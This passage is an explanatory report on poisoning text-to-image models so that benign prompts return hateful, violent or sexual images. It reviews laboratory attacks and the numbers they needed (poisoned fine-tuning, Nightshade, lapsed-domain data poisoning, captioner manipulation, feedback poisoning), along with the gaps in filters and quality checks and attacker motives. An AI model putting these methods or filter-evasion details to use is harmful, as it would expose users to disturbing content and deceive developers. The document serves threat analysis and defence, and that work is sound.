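# Who would poison image generators to produce disturbing content, and why

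## How an ordinary request can return a disturbing image

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL·E, produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Some of these models run only on their owners' servers. Others are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters. Most people type benign prompts, asking for harmless things such as a cat, a birthday card or a logo. Someone who tampers with a model's training can make such a prompt return disturbing content, meaning sexual, violent, gory or hateful imagery that the user did not ask for. Wu, Yu and colleagues did this in the laboratory with at most twenty altered training examples, making "a photo of a cat" produce a hateful meme (*On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, 2023). There is no known confirmed case of anyone doing this to real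 users. Who might want to, and what would hinder them, depends largely on how these models learn.

### How a model links words to pictures

Developers train a text-to-image model on captioned pictures. In the most common design, they add random noise to each picture and adjust the model until it can remove the noise using the caption as a guide. To produce a new picture, the trained model starts from pure noise. One component turns the prompt into a string of numbers, a second removes the noise step by step, guided by those numbers, and a third converts the result into a full-size image. The model learns the word "dog" only from the pictures captioned with it, so the word stands for whatever those pictures had in common.

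Changing the image-caption pairs that a model trains on changes what it produces for a word. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) paired captions about dogs with pictures of cats. Once the training data held enough of these pairs to outweigh the correct ones, a prompt for a dog returned a cat. The same method works with disturbing pictures, as Wu and colleagues showed with their cat memes.

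A few bad pairs can spoil a word in a collection of hundreds of millions of good ones because they only have to outweigh the pictures tied to that word and its close relations. Shan and colleagues counted words in LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of 600 million captioned pictures, and found that more than 92% of the nouns each appeared with less than 0.04% of the pictures, or about 240,000. Even "dog" appeared with only 0.1%. When related words such as "puppy" and "wolf" were included, over 92% of the concepts were still each linked to less than 0.2% of the collection.

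Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, further reduces the number of clean examples that can outweigh the poisoned ones. It is very common because training a model from scratch is so expensive. Shan and colleagues put the cost of training the first version of Stable Diffusion at 150,000 hours of processor time, or about $600,000. In a fine-tuning set of a few hundred pictures, a handful of bad image-caption pairs is a noticeable share.

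### Five explanations that people confuse

Someone who asks for a picture of a cat and gets gore cannot tell from the image what went wrong. At least five explanations are possible, and people tend to conflate them.

Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a chosen way. A developer unknowingly collects these examples and trains the model on them, without the poisoner ever handling the model. Poisoned weights are a finished model that someone has deliberately altered by further training before passing it on. The poisoner does this training, then has to get other people to use the altered model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, makes the same distinction based on whether the attacker controls some of the training data or the model's parameters.

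Research papers often use "poisoning" both for tampering with a model's weights and for planting images in its training data. A paper's threat model, its stated assumptions about an attacker's goal, knowledge and access, can show which kind of poisoning is meant. Wu and colleagues assumed an attacker with full control of the fine-tuning. Their cat experiment therefore produced poisoned weights and is weak evidence about what a stranger could achieve by posting pictures online.

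A user can deliberately word a request to get a harmful picture from a sound model, which involves no tampering. Much of the published research on "unsafe" image generation measures how models respond to such requests. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes a test of five open models in which hate-speech prompts produced unsafe content 46.0% of the time and self-harm prompts 34.5%. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) reports a test of 1,184 prompts chosen to draw out unsafe pictures, with all external safety mechanisms switched off. These figures help in judging how readily a model serves a person with bad intentions, but they don't measure how often an ordinary request such as "cat" returns a disturbing image.

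Malware hidden in a model file runs on the computer of whoever opens the file. It might steal passwords while the model's pictures stay normal. NIST says that scanning model files helps against some of these risks, but that detecting deliberately altered behaviour in a model requires new methods. A clean malware scan is therefore not evidence that the model will still produce a picture of a cat when asked for one.

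The last explanation is accident. Web collections contain a great deal of disturbing material that nobody planted to harm a model. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) cites an audit that found depictions of rape, pornography and racist slurs in LAION-400M, another public collection. Such material might affect the images a model returns for innocent requests, and researchers have measured whether it does.

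### What sound models return

In *Unsafe Diffusion*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2023) generated about 17,000 images with four models and sorted the unsafe ones into five categories: sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political. Their "disturbing" category is narrower than disturbing content as defined above, which also includes sexual, violent and hateful images. Political images fall under that definition only if they are also hateful, violent or sexual.

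Across all prompts, harmful and harmless, 14.56% of the images were unsafe. For the harmless prompts, which were captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the average was 0.50%, and the four models ranged from 0.27% to 0.73%. These figures count images flagged by an automatic classifier. The researchers found that only some of the flagged images were unsafe, so the true rate was even lower. Qu (2023), in *On the Generation of Unsafe Images and Hateful Memes From Text-To-Image Models*, a summary for general readers, argued that even half a percent matters when so many people use the models. At that rate, a million harmless requests would produce 5,000 flagged images, which partly supports her argument. But the figure is now out of date because it describes early models, one of which was an open replica of DALL·E 2 rather than the commercial product.

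In *No Safe Dose* (2026), Friedrich, Helff and colleagues trained the same model several times on collections that differed in size and in the share of unsafe pictures, from none to 9.6%. They gave each version 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 prompts meant to elicit unsafe images. On the safe prompts, between 0.5% and 1.5% of the pictures were flagged, and the share of unsafe training data made no measurable difference. In the full-size comparison, the model trained on the highest share of unsafe pictures returned five flagged pictures out of 1,000, while the model trained on none returned twelve. Friedrich and colleagues attribute the whole 1% to classifier noise. On the unsafe prompts, the flagged share rose from 18.3% to 29.2% as the share of unsafe training data increased.

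The two studies used different models and different classifiers, so the rise from 0.5% to about 1% does not show that models have become worse for innocent users. Neither figure comes from a live commercial service with its filters running. Friedrich and colleagues trained their own fairly small models, largely on pictures made by other AI systems.

The heaviest dose in *No Safe Dose*, about 829,000 unsafe examples including duplicates, had no visible effect on ordinary requests, whereas Wu and colleagues needed only twenty examples when they tampered with a model deliberately. Two differences probably explain this. First, an unsafe picture with an accurate caption teaches the model what to draw when someone asks for that content, but Wu and colleagues gave their hateful pictures a harmless caption. Second, they fine-tuned a finished model on those pairs alone, with no ordinary cat pictures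 in the same round of training to preserve the word's usual meaning. Unsafe images in ordinary training data are therefore a poor explanation for a model that keeps answering one harmless prompt with the same disturbing picture.

### Where tampering can enter

The widest entry point is the open web. Shan and colleagues describe training collections of 500 million to 5 billion scraped pictures with very little moderation, mostly an automatic check that the caption fits the picture. Many of these collections are only lists of links and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures later. Whoever controls a web address by then also controls the picture. Lapsed addresses go on sale, and Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought influence over 0.01% of LAION-400M. The captions stay fixed in the published list, however, so an attacker who uses this route can change the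 pictures but not the captions. The route has also narrowed since Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of ten collections. Six adopted integrity checks, which let a developer confirm that a downloaded file is the one originally listed.

Attackers have fewer opportunities to tamper with data that a company buys for fine-tuning, or with a fine-tuning job that it hands to a contractor, but they can influence the model much more when they do. The data supplier chooses both the pictures and the captions, and the set is small. A dishonest supplier commits data poisoning, while a dishonest contractor who trains the model delivers poisoned weights. Wu and colleagues note that such a contractor could leave the model's general performance intact, so the customer's usual quality checks would not detect the tampering.

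An attacker can also publish an altered model. Developers routinely build on models that strangers have uploaded to sharing sites such as Hugging Face, so one altered model can end up in many applications. Fine-tuning the model does not reliably remove the hidden behaviour, and NIST cites research in which it survived.

### The attack chain

Getting a bad example into a collection achieves nothing by itself. Before a poisoned example harms a user and rewards the attacker, a whole series of steps must succeed, here called the attack chain:

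1. A developer collects the example.
2. The example survives data filtering.
3. The model learns the link between the harmless words and the disturbing picture.
4. The resulting image passes the output filter, a separate program that inspects a generated picture and blocks it if it looks unsafe.
5. A user types the affected prompt and sees the image.
6. The attacker gains something from it, such as money, publicity, or the distress of people the attacker dislikes.

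Because the chances multiply, an attacker would succeed less than 2% of the time if each step had a 50% chance of working once the previous one had. The 50% figure is invented for illustration.

Disturbing pictures face an additional obstacle at the second step. Shan and colleagues first tried a simple attack that pairs a picture of a cat with a caption about a dog, which only a check of caption against picture would catch. A gory picture captioned "cat" can fail that check and can also fail a safety classifier, where the developer runs one. Neither check catches everything. Friedrich and colleagues used one classifier to pass 7.85 million pictures as safe, but a majority vote of three others still rated 1.0% of them, nearly 80,000, as unsafe. NIST says that finding poisoned examples in a large body of data may be very difficult.

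The type of image also affects whether the output filter catches it. Wu and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion's built-in checker classifies Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character that hate groups adopted, as safe. Another classifier was more than 90% accurate on unsafe images in general but 44.19% accurate on hateful memes. Almost anyone can recognize nudity or gore, but recognizing a hateful meme requires knowing what the symbol means. An attacker who wants to spread hate is therefore more likely to get past the filter than one who wants to spread pornography. Someone running a downloaded model at home may have no output filter at all, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its built-in protections.

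An attacker who releases a model with poisoned weights doesn't need a developer to collect poisoned images and has no data filter to get past. The attacker can also test, before releasing the model, whether it has learned to link the ordinary request to the disturbing image. But somebody then has to choose that model over the thousands of others available.

At the fifth step, the attacker faces a trade-off whatever the entry point. The more users are likely to type the chosen prompt, the more likely the developer is to try it before release. Wu and colleagues also found that their basic attack affected similar prompts, which makes discovery more likely. They could reduce this spillover, but only with extra work and control over the training.

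### What counts as a documented case

A case counts as documented only when a public record shows that somebody intended the tampering, that a model changed as a result, and that affected output reached real users. A laboratory demonstration does not qualify because its output never reaches the public. Poisoned pictures on a website that no developer scraped do not qualify because they changed no model. A poisoned model on a sharing site does not qualify if nobody has run it, because it has produced no output for users.

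A genuine screenshot of a horrible picture next to an innocent prompt does not prove that someone poisoned the model. Sound models return a flagged picture for up to about one harmless prompt in a hundred. Many of those flags are false alarms, but a large service will still produce some disturbing pictures without an attacker. Repetition is better evidence. If "a photo of a cat" produced the same hateful character thirty times in a hundred while prompts for horses and teapots gave normal results, accident would be hard to believe. That pattern would show that the link between word and picture had changed. To show that somebody changed it deliberately, an investigator would need evidence from outside the model, such as the planted training pairs, the attacker's messages or a confession.

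The standard is strict and will miss some real attacks, especially careful ones, because a user who sees a single disturbing image has good reason to think it is a glitch.

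## What laboratory attacks achieved and what access they assumed

Laboratory researchers know whether a disturbing picture was an accident because they altered the model themselves. They also decide what access to assume the attacker has. In some experiments the attacker runs the training, and in others the attacker can only change pictures on a website. The number of images an attack needs depends heavily on this access.

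### An attacker who runs the training

Wu and colleagues, who presented their cat experiment at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, assumed the most access. Their attacker fully controls the fine-tuning, including every picture, every caption and the length of the training. They used Stable Diffusion 2 and four hateful memes: Pepe the Frog, an antisemitic caricature called Happy Merchant, Porky and Sheeeit. For each meme, they paired 5, 10, 20 or 50 variants with the caption "a photo of a cat", fine-tuned the model on them, and then generated 100 pictures from the same phrase.

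The researchers scored the results with a program that measures how similar two pictures are. With five training images, the pictures generated for the cat prompt averaged 77% resemblance to Happy Merchant but 53% to Pepe. With twenty, the pictures closely resembled the intended meme in all four cases. With fifty, the cats' ears and whiskers had almost disappeared.

A score of 77% is an average degree of likeness, not the share of pictures that were hateful. Even unrelated pictures can score high. When Wu and colleagues compared the unaltered model's pictures of cats with its pictures of trucks, the average was about 60%. Compared with that baseline, five images achieved very little with Pepe. The output still included real cats, alongside cats with some of the meme's features, such as a cartoon style. Five images can therefore corrupt an image generator with some memes but not others, even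 when the attacker runs the training.

The effect did not depend on the exact wording of the prompt. "An image of a cat" and "a picture of a cat" worked about as well as the phrase used in training. Two other versions of Stable Diffusion gave similar scores. The researchers also made the cat prompt return pictures of naked women, but they give only sample pictures of this, with no numbers.

### Side effects and the score that exposed them

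Wu and colleagues call the spillover onto other prompts "side effects". After they fine-tuned the model on cat captions, prompts for a dog, a truck or an airplane also produced pictures resembling the Happy Merchant meme. The meme appeared more strongly for subjects that the unaltered model drew more like cats, so the dog prompt changed more than the truck prompt.

A routine quality check reveals side effects of the poisoning. Researchers often rate image generators by their Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much a large batch of generated pictures differs statistically from real ones, so a lower score is better. Wu and colleagues calculated it from 2,000 pictures, one for each of 2,000 everyday captions. The clean model scored 40.4, and the model they had trained on twenty Happy Merchant images scored about 92. In another of their examples, the score rose from 46.8 with five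 images to 160.3 with fifty, so using more images made the attack both stronger and easier to notice.

The stealthier version of the attack reduced the side effects but was slightly less effective. Its Happy Merchant model had an FID of 49.4, and its models for the other three memes were within 2.3 points of the clean model. A company that checked a supplier's model by FID alone would probably notice a score of 92 but might well accept one of 42.

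Even without the stealthier version, FID is poor at detecting this kind of tampering. It summarizes thousands of pictures, so it reacts to damage spread over many prompts but would barely change if the model went wrong on only one.

*Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* (Sun, Hon and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who distributes a text-to-image model that adds a nearly invisible logo to its pictures. When a user asks a second, unaltered model to edit one of these pictures, the editing model draws the logo visibly. Across six logos, this happened in 32.2% of edits on average. A developer who inspected only the first model's pictures would see nothing wrong with them, and the user would probably blame the editing model.

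Sun and colleagues hid only logos, although they suggest that harmful content could be hidden the same way. In a preliminary test that gives some reason to doubt this, they hid a Mercedes-Benz logo in pictures and asked the editing model to add various objects. The model drew the logo in 45% of cases when asked for a car and in 4% when asked for a bag. A hidden hateful symbol would presumably also need a suitable edit to appear, and an output filter on the editing service could still block the result. The researchers' defence, which regenerates the picture's background before editing, stopped 92.3% of the attacks from altered models.

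### What full control leaves unproven

A stranger who only posts pictures online has none of the control that Wu and colleagues assumed. Their experiment has other gaps, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Programs did all the scoring, so no person judged whether the pictures were recognizable as the memes or upsetting. Every prompt named a single thing, whereas real requests often combine several. To limit misuse, the researchers avoided pairing a meme with a prompt that the people it targets would be likely to type.

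The researchers tested no closed models, because academics cannot freely fine-tune systems such as DALL·E. They expect the attack to work there too, since closed models also turn the prompt into numbers that guide image generation. This is a reasonable guess about the mechanism, but an attacker would still need someone inside the company or at one of its suppliers to carry out the training.

### Attackers who can only supply data

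For Nightshade, a tool artists use to deter companies from training on their work, Shan and colleagues assumed an attacker who can add captioned pictures to the training data but has no access to the training process or the finished model. They trained one model from scratch on a million captioned pictures and updated three existing models, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, with 100,000 new pictures each. They targeted 121 everyday objects and art styles.

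Crude mislabelling required hundreds of pictures to work. When Shan and colleagues added 500 mismatched pairs to the million training pairs, human raters judged that 82% of the pictures the model then generated did not match the prompt. With 1,000 mismatched pairs, this rose to 98%. An automatic check that compared captions with pictures caught 89% of the mismatched pairs but also rejected 10% of the clean ones.

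Nightshade largely defeats this check. To a person, a Nightshade picture still looks like what its caption describes, such as a dog, but small changes make a model in training process it as something else, such as a cat. Fewer than 100 of these pictures could change what Stable Diffusion XL produced for a word. With 50, the attack succeeded 70 to 80% of the time. The automatic check caught only 47% of the poisoned pictures.

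This evidence is firmer than that of Wu and colleagues in two ways. Shan and colleagues recruited 185 people to rate pictures, and they tried more than 300 differently worded prompts for each poisoned word, including some that asked for the dog in a rainforest or in the style of Van Gogh. The attack succeeded at least 89% of the time on every type of prompt.

However, an attack counted as a success whenever the picture failed to show what the user had asked for, which also happens with a clean model in up to 8% of cases. An artist who wants to spoil a model may be satisfied with any wrong picture, such as a six-legged dog, but an attacker who wants to show people something disturbing needs a particular kind. The sample pictures do show the intended substitute, such as a cow in place of a car, but the success rates do not measure how often it appeared.

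The poisoned pictures also affected neighbouring words, much like the side effects in the cat experiment. With 100 poisoned pictures, words very close in meaning to the target failed 76% of the time, while distant ones failed 5% of the time, which is no worse than a clean model. Poisoning many words at once did general damage. After Shan and colleagues had attacked 250 different words with 100 pictures each, Stable Diffusion XL's FID rose from 15.0 to 39.6 and its pictures became noticeably worse even for words that nobody had attacked. (These scores are not comparable with those of Wu and colleagues, whose clean model started at 40.4.)

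All the substitutes in the Nightshade experiments were ordinary objects and styles. The closest thing to a disturbing version is in *The Alignment Illusion*, where Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared Nightshade with their own attack. They poisoned fine-tuning data so that requests for a traffic accident would return pictures with blood. The share with blood rose from 3% to 44% in Stable Diffusion XL and from 5% to 84% in Stable Diffusion 3.5. This suggests that poisoned data can add violent content that the user did not ask for. But people already associate blood with traffic accidents, so getting a model to add it there is a smaller change than getting it to produce gore for the prompt "cat".

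### How far the small numbers carry

The figure of about 100 pictures comes from training sets much smaller than the web collections behind the leading models. The model that Shan and colleagues trained from scratch had, on average, only about 2,260 clean training pictures related to each word they attacked. When they added more related clean pictures, the attack needed proportionally more poisoned ones, about 2% of the related clean data.

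If that proportion held at full scale, attacking a model trained from scratch would be a large undertaking. In a collection of 600 million pictures, a word linked to 0.2% of them has 1.2 million related pictures, and 2% of those is 24,000. This is a rough estimate, because Shan and colleagues did not train a model of that size. The attacker would also have to post many more than 24,000 pictures, because developers would not collect them all.

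Updating an existing model is much riskier for the developer. Shan and colleagues updated three models that had learned each word from an average of 986,000 related pictures, and about 100 poisoned ones still overrode that training. If related pictures were as common in the update as in a 600-million-picture collection, 100,000 new pictures would include only about 160 for each word to offset the poisoned ones. Earlier training therefore offers little protection, and the size and origin of the latest batch matter most.

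Further training on clean data removes the effect of poisoning only slowly. Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 pictures and then trained it on 200,000 clean ones, and the attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

### Buying a place in the training data

Carlini and colleagues priced a set of lapsed web addresses at $60. Buying them would have given an attacker control of about 40,000 pictures in LAION-400M, or 0.01% of the collection, but not of their captions. If "cat" appears in about 0.1% of LAION-400M captions, as "dog" does in LAION-Aesthetic, a random 40,000 pictures would include only about 40 with a cat caption. An attacker would have to look for addresses whose pictures have suitable captions, which leaves fewer to choose from and may raise the price.

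The researchers also checked whether anyone still downloaded these lists. They bought several lapsed addresses for each of ten collections and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but their server returned only an error message.

The researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the collection. They could have bought the web addresses of those pictures for $1,000. They then trained a version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions but does not generate pictures. They made it misidentify a chosen picture in 60% of attempts, and made Stable Diffusion's safety filter class a chosen picture as unsafe in over 90%. In practice, the attack on the filter would block an innocent picture, which is almost the opposite of showing a user a disturbing one.

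The $60 figure is therefore the price of access, not of making an image generator produce gore. Many text-to-image models use CLIP to turn the prompt into numbers, so a corrupted CLIP might affect their pictures, but Carlini and colleagues did not test this.

They also looked for signs that someone had already used the method. In an older collection, Conceptual Captions, one address had changed hands and now returned different pictures, but the new owner was a speculator showing advertisements. They also searched copies of LAION-400M downloaded up to August 2022 and found nothing malicious.

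### Getting the developer's software to write the wrong caption

Fixed captions are becoming less of an obstacle to this attack, because developers increasingly replace the captions found on the web with more detailed ones written by a captioning model. An attacker who controls the picture may then also influence the caption.

Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) attacked this captioning step in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*. (This is a different Wu, who worked with several of Nightshade's creators.) Their attacker alters pictures so that a captioning model consistently describes them as something they are not. The developer's own software then produces the mismatched pairs, and a small number of these changed what a text-to-image model generated. The attack also worked on commercial captioning services from Google and Microsoft, succeeding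 over 73% of the time without inside knowledge of the systems. That percentage covers only the captions and does not show what a commercial image generator would have drawn after training on them. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues report that defences can work but that an attacker who knows about them can adapt, and they expect the contest between attackers and defenders to make training data worse and more expensive.

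The captioning step has also become easier to manipulate precisely. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) changed 7 of the 577 patches into which a captioning model divides a picture, about 1.2%, and obtained a chosen caption 94 to 96% of the time. Some captions were offensive, and some used slang that moderation filters miss. Parekh attacked only captioning models and did not train an image generator on the results.

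To put disturbing content into an image generator this way, an attacker would have to make a captioning model describe a gory picture as a cat. Neither paper reports that. The picture would also have to get past any safety classifier, which is more likely to miss a hateful meme than gore.

### Corrupting the feedback

Many developers now add a last stage of training based on human preferences. People compare pairs of pictures, and the developer trains a scoring program on their choices, then adjusts the model until its pictures score well. Some developers skip the scoring program and train the model directly on the comparisons. Duan and colleagues surveyed 14 text-to-image models released since mid-2023. They found no explicit report of this stage before May 2025, but every model with a public technical report since August 2025 had gone through it. Their attack, BadReward, plants misleading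 comparisons in the data used for this stage.

In the simpler version, the attacker submits labelled comparisons that always mark the picture with blood as the better one. In the more realistic version, the attacker supplies only the pairs of pictures, and honest people choose between them. One picture in each pair looks harmless and is plainly better than the other, so people usually pick it. The attacker has slightly altered that picture so that, as measured by the developer's software, it has the features of a picture with blood. Training on these comparisons then pushes the model towards generating pictures with blood.

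Duan and colleagues used the realistic version on about 900 of 44,900 comparisons (2%). Afterwards, between 41% and 93% of the pictures for traffic-accident prompts contained blood, depending on the model and the training method, as judged by a majority vote of three AI models. Quality on ordinary prompts hardly changed, so the kind of check that exposed the first cat experiment would have found nothing. In a small test, human raters preferred the doctored picture in 92% of 120 pairs and flagged fewer than 1% of them as odd.

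An output filter called Q16 reduced the share of traffic-accident pictures that both contained blood and reached the user from 62% to 4%, but it rejected three quarters of all the pictures, including many with no blood. Stable Diffusion's built-in checker let almost everything through and reduced the share only to 59%.

BadReward requires access that is harder to get than one might expect from the small percentage. The attacker must get pictures into the set that the raters compare, and Duan and colleagues say they assumed this was possible and did not verify it. The attacker must also know which open image-recognition software the developer builds on. Of the six goals, only blood was violent or gory. The others were biases and oddities, such as making every fruit a strawberry or every chief executive bald.

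BadReward could not reliably get Stable Diffusion 3.5 to draw cats in an anime style, succeeding in 2% of pictures with one training method and 16% with the other. Duan and colleagues think this is because the model almost never draws such cats to begin with. The method that reached 2% rewards pictures the model itself produces, so it can strengthen only what the model already draws occasionally. If they are right, this attack would have little chance of making a model draw gore for an ordinary prompt like "cat" when the model practically never does so already.

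Training on clean feedback can also weaken earlier tampering. Duan and colleagues altered Stable Diffusion 3.5 so that requests for a "joker" returned Donald Trump, then ran clean feedback training on varied joker prompts, and the effect gradually faded. Wu and colleagues had less success when they fine-tuned a poisoned model on ten pictures of a cartoon car. The cat prompt still returned pictures with more than 75% resemblance to Happy Merchant. The joker repair probably worked better because it retrained the model on the corrupted word. A developer who does not suspect tampering has no particular reason to choose the right word for retraining.

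### Is there a fixed number of poisoned samples?

Souly and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. This result has encouraged the idea that a small, fixed number of poisoned samples will corrupt a model of any size.

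None of the image experiments described here shows anything comparable. The closest is the Nightshade test in which Shan and colleagues added clean data, but the number of poisoned pictures needed did not stay fixed. The two findings need not conflict. Souly and colleagues used a trigger phrase that ordinary text does not contain, so extra clean text gave the models no competing meaning for it. "Cat" already has a meaning, and every correctly captioned cat picture reinforces it. An attacker who wanted an image generator to misbehave on an odd code word might need only a fixed number of poisoned pictures, but ordinary users would never type that word.

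None of these experiments combined an outsider's access with a disturbing picture for a prompt as innocent as "a photo of a cat".

| Study | Access assumed | Poisoned samples | Content produced | Not tested or left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Full control of fine-tuning | 5 to 50 images; 20 worked for all four memes | Hateful memes for "a photo of a cat"; some nudity | Human judges, closed models, prompts that name several things |
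| Sun and colleagues | Distributing an altered model | The attacker fine-tunes the model directly | Hidden logos that appear during later editing | Disturbing content |
| Shan and colleagues | Adding captioned pictures to training data | About 100 for one word | Wrong objects and art styles | Disturbing content; training from scratch on hundreds of millions of pictures |
| Carlini and colleagues | Replacing pictures at lapsed web addresses, with captions fixed | 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the collection | Wrong classifications by a model that matches pictures with text | Any image generator |
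| Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues | Supplying pictures that the developer's software captions wrongly | A small number | Mislabelled training pairs that changed a generator's output | What a commercial generator would draw after training on such pairs |
| Parekh | Altering a picture before a model captions it | None; the attack changes 1.2% of one picture | Chosen captions, some of them offensive | Any image generator |
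| Duan and colleagues | Submitting picture pairs to human raters and knowing the developer's image-recognition software | 2% of comparisons, about 900 | Blood in pictures of traffic accidents; biases and odd styles | Whether an attacker could reach a real rating workforce |
| Souly and colleagues | Adding documents to a language model's training text | About 250 documents | Gibberish after a trigger phrase | Any image generator |

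## Damaging the reputation of a commercial image service

Someone who wants to embarrass a company needs only one disturbing picture that journalists can reproduce, which is less than most laboratory attacks try to achieve. The attacker can type the affected prompt and send the result to a newspaper instead of waiting for ordinary users to find it. The attacker can therefore target a rare prompt, which the developer is less likely to test before release and which has fewer clean training images for the poisoned ones to outweigh.

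Hershkovitz (2026) writes in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, that competitors, insiders and cybercriminals all have plausible ways to poison a model. His four main cases are a chatbot that its users corrupted, the manipulation of Wikipedia and LAION, a Russian-linked propaganda network, and a study of models for the drug warfarin. None involves a competitor or an extortionist, so any judgement about those two must be based on what they would gain and what would stop them.

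### Large services and small ones

Wu and colleagues describe a company that downloads its model or pays a third party to train it, which lets an attacker supply poisoned weights. As a precedent, they cite a language model that someone altered to output one false fact while answering other questions accurately. The altered model passed safety evaluations and reached Hugging Face, but this example doesn't show a poisoned model reaching a service that people use.

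A large company that trains its own model is a much harder target than a small one that downloads its model, but an attacker has more to gain from embarrassing it. An outsider has to complete every step of the attack without knowing when the company will next train, and the company probably has staff who test new versions. If the attack succeeds, however, a scandal at a famous company will be widely reported, while few people will read about an app they have never heard of. A small company can also replace a bad model by downloading another.

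An exception is a product that runs on a model another company trained. Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer, ran on technology from OpenAI, and Cici, an app from TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, did so at least in part. Anyone who altered a model at a supplier of that size could embarrass several well-known brands at once. But these companies buy from a known developer under contract, so an attacker would have to get inside that developer and could not just upload a file and hope it was used.

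### A competitor

A competitor would hope to win the customers who leave the service after a scandal. Where several companies offer image generators, those customers could go to any of them, so the attacker would take all the risk but gain only some of the customers. The scandal might also put people off image generators altogether, including the attacker's own. The gain is clearest when two small apps compete for the same users.

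A rival firm has the technical skill but normally no access to the other company's training. If it posts poisoned pictures on the open web, it may end up with them in its own training data, since developers scrape many of the same sites. It could keep a list of files to leave out, but the list could miss copies that other people post elsewhere, and it would be damning evidence in court. If the firm uploads an altered model instead, it cannot choose who downloads it. To target one particular rival, it would need an accomplice there or at one of the rival's suppliers.

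A company would have more to lose than most other attackers if it were caught, because it could be sued for money it actually has and its own reputation would suffer. Several of its employees would probably know about the plan, and any of them could reveal it after falling out with the company.

A competitor's attempt to poison a large rival's model would most likely fail when the images were collected or filtered, before the model trained on them. Against a small rival, it would more likely fail because the rival chose a model other than the poisoned one. The competitor could instead, at almost no risk, open an account with the rival's service, look for the worst picture it will produce, and tip off a reporter.

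### An employee or a contractor

Insiders have the best access, and some hold a grudge. The nearest precedent comes from ByteDance, which dismissed an intern in August 2024. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model*, the company accused him of maliciously interfering with model training in its commercial technology team's research project. It denied that this affected its commercial products or large models. ByteDance also called rumours that the incident involved more than 8,000 graphics processors and millions of dollars in losses "seriously exaggerated", according to NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore*.

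ByteDance then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, in Beijing. It wanted 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), another 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology, Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. The alleged motive was resentment over how the team shared its resources. Tian has since given a narrower account. He admits he acted wrongly but says he shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, which he calls a kind of vigilante justice.

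The outcome became widely known only in October 2026, when Bloomberg reported on a ruling it had seen. The Chinese news articles *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (凤凰网, 2026) and *挑战李飞飞* (IT之家) relayed the report. The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan, a sixteenth of what ByteDance had asked for, and to forfeit all his wages. It reportedly ruled against him for breach of contract, so it is unclear how much of the alleged code tampering the court accepted.

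This is not a documented case of poisoning, although some Chinese coverage called it that. Neither side describes planted training data or a model that learned to misbehave, and nothing in the record suggests that any user saw altered output. By Tian's account, he stopped a colleague's work, while ByteDance says he wrote and altered code that disrupted training and wasted resources. ByteDance did not name the project, but NDTV described the target as infrastructure for training language models. Readers could easily mistake the case for sabotage of an image model because Tian was also first author of an image-generation paper from ByteDance's commercial products and technology department. Yicai Global reported that the paper won an award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, while the lawsuit was pending.

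A second Chinese case did more damage and brought a harsher penalty. According to 星島頭條's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), an engineer in Beijing logged in to servers that his department had been told to stop using and deleted another department's files. Staff noticed and stopped the deletion 17 hours later, after 89 terabytes had been lost, including years of training material and in-house models for turning text into 3D objects. Prosecutors concluded that he wanted room to run an acquaintance's model on his employer's computers. He received five years and ten months in prison and had to pay 204,000 yuan.

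Both men wanted computing power, by their own account or the prosecutors', and neither seems to have cared what the public saw. An insider who did want revenge would find it much easier to delete data than to corrupt it usefully. Deletion takes one command and hurts the employer at once, while poisoning a model takes skill and patience, and colleagues may retrain the model, compare it with the previous version or drop it before release. In a large company, the attack would probably fail at this stage, before the model reached the public.

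The two cases also give some idea of the risk to insiders. Few people have access to a company's training systems, and their logins leave records. But the penalties varied greatly. Tian's new company has raised nearly $30 million, so being caught did not end his career. News reports would not include insiders whose employers never noticed, or noticed and kept quiet.

A contractor who trains a model for a small service has more control than most employees of a large one. The contractor has the full control over fine-tuning that Wu and colleagues assumed in their experiments, and the client may have no one who can check the work beyond looking at sample pictures. But it is hard to see what the contractor would gain, unless the two quarrel over money, and the client would know whom to suspect. If the client kept a copy of the original model, it could give both versions the same prompt to see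 whether the contractor's work caused the problem.

Employees who want to expose a company's image generator can also do so lawfully. In 2024 Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, notified the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, about disturbing pictures from Copilot Designer. Nover reports in *Troubling images plague Microsoft’s Copilot* that the broadcaster CNBC reproduced Jones's results and that Microsoft began blocking some of the terms that had led to them. Jones had found the pictures while testing the product for weaknesses and did not have to alter anything.

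### An extortionist

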